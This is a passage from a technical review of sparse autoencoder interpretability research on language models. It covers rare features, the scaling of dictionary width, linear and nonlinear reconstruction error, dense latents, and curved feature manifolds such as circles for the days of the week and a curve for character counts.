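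This is a problem for the coffee shop argument. If an Einstein latent is a convenient bundle of common features, a coffee shop latent could be one too, and finding it would not reveal a rare feature in the network. The sparsity penalty encourages such bundles. On a French legal text where French has strength 3 and legal vocabulary strength 2, the toy dictionary needs two active latents. A single latent along $(3, 2, 0)$ would give the same reconstruction at half the penalty, so training favors adding it when the dictionary has spare latents.

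But a direction can resemble a mixture of others and still be a separate feature. The tenancy direction, $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, overlaps with legal vocabulary, which accounts for 36 percent of its squared length. A meta-SAE would correctly detect that overlap, yet tenancy is by construction a separate feature of the toy network. In superposition, a network might well place Einstein's direction near those of related concepts. The meta-SAE used only the dictionary's directions and no information about how the network uses them, so it cannot distinguish a bundle of features from a single feature that overlaps with others. A better test would remove only the part of the Einstein direction that the common directions cannot reproduce, then check whether the model starts confusing him with other famous German scientists.

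Larger dictionaries would produce more latents even from a network with no features left to find. Shi's survey describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data whose only features were two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two, over a wide range of penalty strengths. The same group found that in GPT-2 small, a simple yes-or-no property of a prompt was spread over at least ten latents, which responded to small, mostly separate groups of prompts with no obvious meaning.

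Widening a dictionary can also make previously good latents worse. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short", because a more specific latent for "short" activated in its place. Chanin and colleagues call this effect absorption and found that it became more common as dictionaries got wider. Someone looking at the list of latents would see a new one for "short", but the network had represented the word's first letter all along.

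Tests with known concepts are more encouraging. Gao's group assembled 61 classification tasks, such as recognising a text's sentiment or language, and measured how well the single best latent performed each one. Dictionaries with more latents generally did better. But the tasks mostly involve common properties, so they provide little evidence about rare ones such as coffee shops.

### The cost of looking further

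Testing Olah's estimate directly would take a dictionary of about 1.3 billion latents, a hundred times his 13 million. For a model like Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, that dictionary would have about 9 trillion weights, roughly a thousand times as many as the model itself.

Training computation grows faster than dictionary width. Anthropic's April 2024 update states that it is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed rose as about $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. A hundred times as many latents would therefore need about 20 times as many tokens and 2,000 times as much computation. Rare features would probably require even more. Gao's largest dictionary was trained on 40 billion tokens, so a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about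 40 times. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* states that the $n^{0.65}$ trend must break eventually, because otherwise the number of tokens from which each latent learns would approach zero.

Extra latents may not all go to rare features either. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show mathematically in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that a growing dictionary can be slow to discover rarer features if putting more latents on common, curved features keeps reducing its error.

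Some methods need less computation. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides a dictionary into several smaller ones and trains a router to send each activation to just one of them. This gave lower error for the same amount of computation. But some latents appeared in more than one of the smaller dictionaries, and the method reduces computation by far less than the orders of magnitude Olah had in mind. The single-layer dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* still have at most about a million latents.

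### Rare features and the four questions

Olah's proposal does well on the first question, what a posit predicts besides the error. Together with Templeton's rule, it predicts which concepts should lack a latent and about how wide a dictionary must be for each to get one. These predictions are easier to check than most claims about the inside of a network.

It does less well on whether the prediction came first. Templeton's group found the rule before Olah wrote his note, using the same three dictionaries that fit it. However, extrapolating the rule to larger dictionaries gives a real forecast. In a dictionary with 100 million live latents, a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens should have a slightly better than even chance of having its own latent. Testing this would take only about eight times as many live latents as Templeton's group had, so it is much more practical than looking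 for all of Olah's features.

The evidence so far does not distinguish well between rare features and rival explanations. A dictionary that only clusters activations would also find common words first, and bundles of common features would also appear as new latents in wider dictionaries. These explanations do, however, lead to different predictions about interventions. If Claude has a feature for a particular coffee shop, removing its direction should remove Claude's knowledge of the shop but leave its knowledge of the neighbourhood, coffee and similar shops intact. If Claude represents the shop as a combination of common features, removing any single direction should not have such a narrow effect. Researchers would have to choose the shops beforehand and include some too rare to have a latent in the current dictionary.

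Olah did not say what result would change his mind, and his suggestion that some features may be impossible to find makes it easy to explain away a failure. Templeton's rule mostly fixes this problem, because if concepts well above the threshold frequency kept failing to appear in properly trained dictionaries, it would be hard to keep attributing their absence to dictionary width.

The proposal is much weaker as an explanation of reconstruction error. On Engels's fit, widening the dictionary could remove at most about 40 percent of the error at 16,000 latents and 15 percent at a million, and some of that reduction probably comes from finer copies of features already found. For the largest dictionaries, the missing features may be like Pluto, real but much too small to account for the error. Olah's argument was about how many features a network has, and he never claimed that the missing ones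 explain most of the error. A network can have a great many features that are almost never active and so add little to the error.

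## Dense or nonlinear structure that larger dictionaries would leave behind

On the curve fitted to Google's dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B, most of the error at large widths is a constant that extra latents do not reduce. Engels and colleagues, who fitted the curve, proposed that some of it comes from the activations themselves. They assume only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, and write an activation as

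$$x = \sum_i w_i\,y_i + \text{Dense}(x)$$

Here the $y_i$ are the directions of sparse features and the $w_i$ are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero on any one token. $\text{Dense}(x)$ is everything else, which could be noise, nonlinear features or any other structure that does not fit into a few dimensions.

If a dictionary has learned the $m$ most common features, its error is

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{Dense}(x) + \sum_{i>m} w_i\,y_i + \text{Introduced}(x)$$

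The sum is the contribution of the missing features, which shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. $\text{Introduced}(x)$ is the error the dictionary makes on features it already has, such as getting their strengths wrong. The curve alone can't show whether a constant error at large widths comes from the dense component, which would be hidden structure in the network, or from introduced error, which would not.

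### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels measures how much of the error a linear regression can predict from the activation $x$. The regression finds the matrix $B$ and the constant vector $c$ that bring $Bx + c$ as close as possible to the error on average.

In the toy network, the dictionary had no latent for tenancy disputes, so it turned the activation $(3, 5, 4)$ into $(3, 5, 0)$. Its error is always the third number of the activation, so a matrix that keeps the third number and sets the other two to zero predicts the error exactly. A missing feature can therefore leave an error that is a linear function of the activation, even though the dictionary is nonlinear.

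Errors on features the dictionary has already learned often follow a different pattern. Suppose the penalty makes the dictionary ignore the legal feature when its strength is 0.9 but represent it perfectly when its strength is 3. If strengths of 0, 0.9 and 3 are equally common, the errors are 0, 0.9 and 0. Because the error rises and then falls as the feature gets stronger, the best straight-line fit predicts only about 5 percent of its variance.

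Engels and colleagues ran the regression on dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 tokens of each, because early tokens are easier for dictionaries to reconstruct. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of the roughly 247,000 remaining activations and tested them on the rest. They scored the predictions by R-squared, the share of variance explained.

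R-squared for the error vector ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across dictionaries, and was lower for wider dictionaries and those with a higher L0. In their abstract, Engels and colleagues summarize this as predicting about half of the error vector, but Shi and colleagues caution that the score is an average over the vector's coordinates, which can differ from the share of total variance predicted. For example, suppose the regression predicts 10 percent of a coordinate with a variance of 9 and 90 percent of a coordinate with a variance of 1. The average score is 0.5, but the regression has predicted only 1.8 of the total variance of 10, or 18 percent.

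The regression did more than correct for shrinkage. The reconstructions from Google's dictionaries were about 10 percent shorter than the activations, and a regression could predict that part of the error by returning a small multiple of the activation. If it did only that, its predictions would have a cosine similarity near 1 with the activations, but the measured similarity was about 0.5.

The regression splits the error into two parts:

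$$\text{LinearError}(x) = Bx + c, \qquad \text{NonlinearError}(x) = x - \hat{x} - (Bx + c)$$

The nonlinear FVU is the variance of the nonlinear part divided by the variance of the activations. It is zero for the toy dictionary with the missing tenancy feature.

In the two middle layers with the most dictionaries (layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B), the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed L0, over the widths that Google released, and only the linear part shrank. The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. At four other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as the dictionaries got wider, though there were too few dictionaries to be sure of the trend.

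### What the nonlinear part might consist of

"Nonlinear error" refers only to what a linear regression fails to predict, not to a known structure. Engels and colleagues suspect that most of it is introduced error, and that most of the dense component ends up in the linear part along with the missing features.

Their figures allow a rough estimate. In the dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the two parts of the error were about equal. The fitted curve gives a total error of 0.31 at that width, so each part would be about 0.155. If the nonlinear part stays at 0.155 while the total levels off at 0.186, about 0.03 remains for the dense component. On this interpretation, the dictionary's own mistakes would cause around five sixths of the error that remains in a very large dictionary.

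The nonlinear FVU also fell when L0 was higher. We would expect this if many of the mistakes involve features too weak to be worth an active latent, like the legal feature at 0.9. But extra active latents would also help a dictionary approximate dense structure, so the result isn't decisive.

Engels's team tested the split on artificial activations for which they knew the right answer. They used a dictionary's own reconstructions, since these really are sparse sums of known directions. They deleted latents to imitate missing features, added noise to the activations to imitate a dense component, and added noise to the dictionary's output to imitate introduced error. The correlation between the estimate and the corresponding noise was 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for introduced error. Each estimate was only weakly correlated with the other kind of noise.

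In a second check, the researchers built activations from 100,000 random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at once. They imitated a dictionary by leaving out some of the directions and reproducing the others perfectly. This setup had no dense component and no introduced error, so the nonlinear part should have been zero however many directions were missing. Instead, it rose and then fell as they removed more directions.

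An example in Shi's survey, where a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$ stores two features, shows how this can happen. If the dictionary has no latents, the error is $h$, which a linear regression on $h$ predicts perfectly. If it has a latent only for $f_1$, the error is $-f_2$, and the regression can predict just half of the error's variance because $h$ also contains $f_1$. The other half, a quarter of the activation's variance, counts as nonlinear. With a good latent for each feature, there is almost no error. The nonlinear part therefore rises from zero to a quarter and falls back to nearly zero as latents are added, although the only thing wrong with the one-latent dictionary was a missing feature.

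Engels and colleagues point out that random directions have also imitated language model activations poorly in other work, and their more realistic check succeeded. The failure of the random-direction check still matters, because superposition is the reason for using a dictionary. Some of the nonlinear error they measure could be ordinary rare features that a linear regression cannot separate from the others. The flat line in the middle layers is some evidence against this, since the nonlinear part should change as more features are found. But if the nonlinear part rises and then falls, it would change only slowly near its peak.

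### Do the two parts behave differently?

If the linear and nonlinear parts have different origins, they should also differ in ways the regression was not fitted to produce. Engels's team looked for several such differences.

They trained a new dictionary on each part of the error from the 16,000-latent dictionary. If the linear part contains more missing features, a dictionary trained on it should reconstruct it better and find more interpretable latents. Both results matched this prediction. The fraction of variance unexplained was about 0.54 for the linear part and 0.59 for the nonlinear part. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent from examples and then use the description to predict where else the latent would be active. Latents from the linear part scored about five percentage points higher.

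Either comparison could have shown no difference or the opposite one, which would have counted against the posit. But the differences are small. One would expect a dictionary trained on little besides missing features to explain much more than 46 percent of the variance. The dictionary for the nonlinear part explained 41 percent of a signal that supposedly contains few features. Without a third dictionary trained on noise with the same overall statistics, it is hard to say which of these numbers is surprising.

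They also used a test based on length. Suppose that French always has a strength of 3 when present, and legal vocabulary a strength of 2. The dot product of the activation with $(3, 2, 0)$ is then 9 for French alone, 4 for legal vocabulary alone and 13 for both, which in each case equals the activation's squared length. The squared length of a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular features should be close to a linear function of the vector, provided their strengths don't vary too much. If noise is equally likely to point in opposite directions, a linear regression is useless for predicting its squared length, because reversing the noise changes the sign of the prediction's linear term but leaves the length unchanged.

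Activations passed this test almost perfectly. For the whole error, regressing its squared length on the activation gave an R-squared of 0.70 to 0.95. Outside the first few layers, the activation predicted the error's length far better than the token's identity did, so the result was not merely due to some words being difficult. When the researchers tested the error's two parts separately across 329 dictionaries, the nonlinear part scored notably lower than the linear part. They concluded that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer features that a larger dictionary would learn.

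This argument has a problem that also affects the comparison of the two new dictionaries. The linear part is $Bx + c$. If the activation is a sum of features $w_i y_i$, the linear part is a sum of $w_i B y_i$ plus a constant, so the features keep their strengths on each token but change direction. Because the linear part is a transformed copy of the activation, it will tend to have interpretable latents and a predictable length regardless of what the dictionary missed. A useful control would multiply the activation by a matrix of similar shape that is unrelated to the error. If the output scored as well as the linear part, the test would provide little evidence about missing features.

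A more direct test measured the effect on the model's text prediction. The researchers replaced layer 20's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction plus one part of the error, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more than expected. The nonlinear part was therefore not harmless noise. But the result does not distinguish hidden structure from error the dictionary introduced, because adding back either would undo damage the dictionary had done.

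If introduced error comes from the encoder choosing the wrong latents or strengths, a better encoder should reduce it. The researchers kept the dictionary's directions and the number of active latents, but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that picks latents for each token one at a time and adjusts their strengths as it goes. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, while the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. This is evidence against the simplest version of the introduced error explanation. Other possible causes include slightly wrong directions in the dictionary, features that the limit on active latents excludes, and structure in the network that no choice of latents could reproduce. Gradient pursuit is also a greedy method, so a better choice of latents may exist.

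The activation at layer 20 is the activation at layer 19 plus the outputs of layer 20's attention and feed-forward components. Regressions from the outputs of dictionaries for such earlier components predicted only 6 to 10 percent of the total error and 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear part. The reconstruction at layer 20 itself, $\hat{x}$, predicted half of the nonlinear part, but some relationship with $\hat{x}$ is unsurprising because the nonlinear error contains $-\hat{x}$ by definition.

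None of these experiments identifies the dense component. They make it fairly likely that the error is a mixture, and they show that the part the regression misses affects the model's behavior. To support a claim about structure in the network, an experiment needs a result that a badly fitted dictionary would not also produce, and so far only the encoder experiment comes close to providing one.

### Are dictionary errors worse than random ones?

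Separate, earlier evidence had suggested that dictionaries were missing something important. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that their errors were "pathological" because inserting a reconstruction into a model damaged its predictions more than a random change of the same size. In GPT-2 small, the reconstruction changed the predicted next-token probabilities by roughly two to four and a half times as much. The dictionaries therefore appeared to be making systematic mistakes in the directions that mattered most.

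The comparison depends on what counts as a random change. Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 numbers, but they vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that they vary in only 50 perpendicular directions and that the later layers respond only to those. Noise spread evenly over all 768 dimensions would have about 6.5 percent of its squared length in those 50. A dictionary's error would probably lie entirely within them, since both the activation and its reconstruction do. The error would then have about 15 times as much squared length there as noise of the same overall size, even if the dictionary had no systematic fault.

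Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, had already found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output more than moving it in a random direction. This comparison was also flawed, as Lee (2024) explains. The direction from an activation $x$ to another activation $x'$ is $x' - x$, so a step along it also removes some of $x$. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of adding new content with the effect of losing the old.

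*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) proposed a baseline that does not use the original activation. Engels and colleagues describe it as a step along the difference between two randomly chosen activations. If the two activations are independent, their difference varies in the same directions and proportions as activations themselves. Against this baseline, dictionary errors no longer had an unusually large effect. For the same reason, a note added to the *Interim research report* in September 2024 expresses less confidence in the report's result.

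The dictionary errors and their effect on the model were real. The excess over chance disappeared because it had come from an unsuitable definition of chance. Someone who had posited a hidden structure to explain why the errors were so harmful would have been explaining a property of the baseline. Similarly, in the search for a tenth planet, part of the discrepancy came from an incorrect mass for Neptune.

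The choice of baseline affects claims about latents too. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* reports that moving an activation along a latent's direction could have more or less effect than the new baseline, depending on the type of dictionary and its L0. A large effect on the output is therefore weak evidence that a direction is one of the network's features, unless the effect is compared with a good baseline.

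### A dictionary trained on medical text

If missing features cause much of the linear error, as Engels suggests, a dictionary that covers only one subject should have room for more of that subject's rare features and leave less linear error.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested something close to this in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Google's general dictionaries. The medical dictionaries explained 15 to 20 percent more variance. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the ear, while the examples from a general dictionary included latents for the words "often" and "used".

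O'Neill and colleagues then applied Engels's regressions to Gemma-2-9B. A linear regression predicted less of the medical dictionaries' error, as the missing feature explanation requires, and they describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. The fall in linear error modestly supports the missing feature explanation, since it might not have happened. It is not conclusive, because medical questions are more alike than general text, and almost any method would reconstruct them more easily.

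The finding that the remaining error is "more purely nonlinear", on the other hand, may follow from arithmetic. Suppose a general dictionary leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained, half of it linear and half nonlinear. If a medical dictionary removes 12 of the 15 points of linear error and leaves the nonlinear error unchanged, the total falls to 18 percent and the nonlinear share rises from 50 to 83 percent. Any better fit that removes only linear error will have this effect, even if it has nothing to do with hidden structure.

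O'Neill and colleagues also report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical dictionaries. Nonlinear FVU is a fraction of the variance of the activations, not of the error, so taken literally, the nonlinear part was larger relative to that variance. That would be hard to reconcile with a fixed nonlinear component in layer 20, because its size would depend on the text and the dictionary. The experiment also doesn't show whether the nonlinear part stays constant as width increases, because the original finding was for a fixed L0, and for Gemma-2-9B the target L0 rose with the width, from 20 to about 650.

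### Latents that are active on many tokens

The latents that dictionaries do learn are better evidence for dense structure. Although training penalizes active latents, many dictionaries contain some that are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. Researchers have often treated these dense latents as a fault of training and tried to remove them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are an artifact of dictionary training. They trained a dictionary on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, found the subspace that its dense latents span, deleted that subspace from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what remained. If dense latents were an artifact, the new dictionary should have had them too, in other directions, but it had almost none. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents,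 dense latents appeared as before. They got the same result with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Many of the dense latents, including most of those active on more than 30 percent of tokens, came in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. A latent can't have a negative value, so a dictionary needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be either positive or negative.

Some dense latents had recognizable functions. In early layers, certain ones tracked the distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph, which a model might well need on every token. Twenty-one dense latents at layer 25 raised or lowered the probability of words beginning with a particular letter. Others lay in directions that have little direct effect on which word comes next. Removing one pair of these changed how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible words. The change was much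 smaller when the researchers froze the network's normalization step, which suggests that the model uses the pair to adjust its confidence.

A group of latents in the middle layers may track whichever topic is current, rather than stand for a fixed concept as features are usually thought to. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such directions and used another language model to judge which topic the resulting text resembled. When the judge had examples from the same text as a guide, about 2 to 5 percent of cases were unclear for the pairs that worked best. With examples from other texts, 53 to 80 percent were unclear. The researchers could not rule out that these directions have a general meaning that is just difficult to describe.

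The retraining experiment is a good test because its result could easily have been different. It supports the claim that activations contain dense structure, without relying on reconstruction error. But dictionaries already represent the structure it found. A quantity that varies along one line needs only two latents, however often it is active, and once the dictionary has them, the quantity adds little to the error. Engels's dense component is, by assumption, spread over too many dimensions for a few latents to capture. Finding dense structure along single lines makes that component more plausible, but doesn't show that it exists or how large it is.

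Dense latents might still cause error indirectly. At a fixed L0, a latent that is active on half of all tokens takes up half a slot per token on average, leaving fewer slots for sparse features. Some dense latents may also not reflect anything dense in the network. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that dictionaries for GPT-2 small acquired many dense latents when they could use 512 at once, which is two thirds of the number of dimensions. With that many active latents, a dictionary can reconstruct activations well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on nearly every token. The latents also seemed less interpretable, and widening the dictionary reduced the error much less. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they examined. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and deleting the subspace would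 have removed these latents too.

Engels and colleagues suggest adding a dense channel to dictionaries, a limited set of directions that can be active on every token without a penalty. This would also test the posit more clearly. If dense structure causes a fixed amount of error, the channel should remove a similar amount at every dictionary width and every L0. If the error comes from features too weak to activate a latent, the benefit should shrink as L0 rises. Researchers would need the same kind of control as for dictionary width, using artificial activations made only of sparse features. A channel with few directions would also miss any part of the dense component that is spread across the whole space, so a small benefit would not rule that part out.

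## Curved features that one-dimensional latents would split

A dictionary needs at most two latents for a quantity that varies along one line, however often it is active, but can use many more for one that curves through several dimensions. In 2024 Engels, Michaud and others reported that language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months of the year around another. Researchers have since used such shapes to explain why dictionaries split single concepts into pieces, and why wider dictionaries might be slow to find rare features.

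### Circles and linearity

A multidimensional feature takes up a subspace of two or more dimensions instead of a single direction. Its possible values often form a curve or surface inside that subspace, which researchers call a feature manifold. An idealized version for the days of the week, numbered from $d = 0$ for Monday, puts each day at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

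One number is enough to give a position on a circle, but the circle lies in two dimensions. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) show rings for days and months in layer 8 of Mistral-7B, an open language model. Moving an activation around a ring changed the model's probabilities for day or month names.

The linear representation hypothesis allows a feature to have more than one dimension, but it restricts the feature's shape. In the July 2024 *Circuits Updates* from Anthropic, Olah worked out what "mathematically linear" would require of a multidimensional feature, such as one for the days of the week. Making Monday more intense has to move its point straight outwards from the origin, and making it weaker has to move it back towards zero. Changing the meaning from Monday to Tuesday changes the angle. Olah thought most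 interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change, but that researchers would have to start again if features weren't mathematically linear.

He also asked when a ring is one feature rather than seven nearby ones, and suggested looking for continuity. If a network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, it makes more sense to treat the days as one continuous feature.

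### A curve that counts characters

The most detailed evidence for a curved feature comes from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some text, such as old emails, has line breaks that keep each line within a fixed width. To predict these breaks, a model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although its tokens carry no character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* by rewrapping ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

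When researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variance. A linear regression on early activations still predicted the count with an R-squared of 0.985, so a close linear fit doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction. The researchers explain the curve as a compromise between giving each count its own perpendicular direction, which would use 150 dimensions, and placing the counts on a straight line, which would make neighboring counts too hard to tell apart.

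In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten tracked the character count. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and two or three were active at a time. Together they reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

Interventions showed that the model uses this curve. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also took a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Changing just the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

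The curved description also led to a successful prediction. Attention heads move information between tokens, and the researchers found one that rotates the curve for the character count until it lines up with a similar curve for the line width. They predicted from the geometry that other heads would have to contribute, and found those heads.

This is good evidence for one curved feature, in a task that the researchers chose partly because models do it well. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude's weights, but T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, an informal write-up, reports latents with similar hill-shaped responses in open models. Ordinary latents already reconstruct the curve in Claude well, so its curvature causes little reconstruction error.

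### Why a dictionary splits a curved feature

The incentive that produced the combined latent for French legal text in the toy dictionary also splits curved features. Suppose a feature varies within a plane and contributes $(3, 4)$ to the activation on some token. Latents along the two axes would need values of 3 and 4, which sum to 7, while a single latent along $(0.6, 0.8)$ would need a value of 5. The single latent incurs a lower penalty whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their values, so training favors a dedicated latent for each commonly occurring angle.

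Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version for penalties that add up values. If a feature is equally likely to point anywhere in its subspace, and the dictionary has a perpendicular set of latents that could reconstruct it exactly, adding any other direction in the subspace still lowers the average loss. The proof does not cover dictionaries that keep a fixed number of latents active. For those, they show that a feature with $d$ dimensions and length $t$ needs at least on the order of

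$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ when only $k < d$ can be active. With one active latent, halving the error doubles this number for a feature in a plane, but multiplies it by 128 for a feature with eight dimensions. If $d$ latents can be active at once, $d$ directions are enough and nothing forces the dictionary to split the feature.

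### Latents that pile up on common features

A dictionary of fixed width that devotes more latents to the days of the week has fewer left for coffee shops. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* works out how serious this could be. The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving a feature $n_i$ latents reduces its loss to $n_i^{-\beta}$. Training then minimizes

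$$\sum_i i^{-(1+\alpha)}\, n_i^{-\beta}, \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $N$ is the number of latents. At the minimum, one more latent must save the same amount whichever feature it goes to, which gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that get at least one latent grows in proportion to the width. If $\beta$ is smaller, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes, and the number of features found grows only as

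$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary a hundred times as wide would find only about 37 times as many features.

A single curved feature can cause this. Michaud's group simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents, with $\alpha = 0.5$, in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed just one latent. The dictionary covered 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold. A $\beta$ of 0.05 would account for these numbers. The last latent on the manifold would then reduce the loss by about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, roughly as much as the one latent for the three-millionth feature.

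Nobody knows the real values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In Google's dictionaries, the frequency of latents fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which Michaud's group read as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because the slope in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative. Another rough estimate of $\alpha$, based on how language models improve with size, is 0.07 to 0.34. To estimate $\beta$, Michaud's group trained dictionaries on artificial hollow spheres and got about 0.05 in six to eight dimensions.

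The result changed when the points varied in length as well as angle. With lengths between 0.5 and 2, the dictionaries stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This is probably because a latent becomes active when the activation's dot product with its encoder direction passes a threshold. An activation of length 1 pointing along that direction has the same dot product as one of length 2 pointing 60 degrees away, so a latent that responds to the first also responds to the second and cannot be limited to a narrow range of angles. Michaud's group consider this the strongest argument that manifolds do little harm in practice, since features that follow Olah's account would vary in length. The argument may not apply to dictionaries that keep only the $K$ largest latents, because scaling up an activation does not change which latents are largest.

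The group also looked for direct signs of the problem. If thousands of latents cover one low-dimensional manifold, many should be nearly parallel. In Google's dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they found no large set of such latents. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor, but in the one dictionary they examined closely, each of those neighbors was dead. Inception-v1, an image classifier, had many more near-parallel latents, though these could be duplicates.

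The absence of near-parallel latents is stronger evidence against heavy crowding on circles than on higher-dimensional shapes. A thousand latents evenly spaced around a circle would have neighbors with a cosine similarity of 0.99998. Ten thousand random directions in eight dimensions would typically be about 20 degrees from their nearest neighbors, a similarity of only 0.94. But the low values of $\beta$ came from features with about this many dimensions.

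Michaud's group leave open whether real dictionaries have this problem. The dictionaries in the character-counting case apparently do not. Gurnee and colleagues found that latents in dictionaries of different sizes covered very similar ranges of the curve, rather than finer ranges as the dictionaries grew, although some latents did split by line width.

### Whether dictionaries keep a curve together

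Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of concepts in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They collected activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for colors, temperatures, ages, places, days, years, formality, sentence length and political bias. They then trained dictionaries of five common designs on 500 million tokens and kept the dictionaries that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

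A dictionary can "capture" a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents, no more than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, or "tile" it with different latents for different regions. On artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, dictionaries captured the shapes best when about four latents were active, and did worse with fewer or more.

The dictionaries for Llama did not capture the manifolds. On average, the variance explained kept rising as the researchers added latents well beyond the number of dimensions. Many latents covered overlapping regions, a condition that Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. The combined output still contained the curves, but no small group of latents contained a whole curve.

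The researchers also looked for a way to find the latents that belong together. They recorded $s_i = 1$ when latent $i$ was active and $s_i = -1$ when it was not, and fitted

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ reflects how often a latent is active, and $J_{ij}$ measures how much one latent being active makes another more or less likely to be active, once everything else is taken into account. Strong values of either sign suggest a shared manifold, because latents on the same manifold may rarely be active together, as with those for different days. On nine latents from three known manifolds, this method clearly separated the groups, while similarity of direction did not. Latents can therefore share a manifold without being close to parallel, which is another weakness of the earlier search for crowding.

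Some of these shapes may be combinations of simpler features. Calendar years form something like a helix, and most dictionaries had some latents for the last digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. One would expect the same latents if the network had one feature for the digit and another for the decade, and the helix were just their sum.

### Dictionaries built from subspaces

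Giving each latent several directions instead of one might avoid splitting curved features. Dalili and Mahdavi built a dictionary called SASA, whose units are groups of directions that switch on and off together. On GPT-2 small, they compared 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token, against ordinary dictionaries that had the same total of 24,576 directions and 120 active latents per token.

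| | SASA | Best ordinary dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| First letters missed by their main latents | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption of concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Score for automated explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The concept families included weekdays, countries and animals. Absorption measures how much of a family's representation ends up in latents other than its main ones. Identifying the member means, for example, using the units that detect weekdays to tell which weekday a text mentions.

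SASA kept related information together much better, but its reconstructions were worse. Its loss in text prediction was 1.3 percent, about four times the 0.3 percent of the best ordinary dictionary. If splitting had been wasting a large share of the latents, a dictionary that avoided it should have had lower error. The comparison is a little unfair to SASA, because a one-dimensional feature still occupies a group of six.

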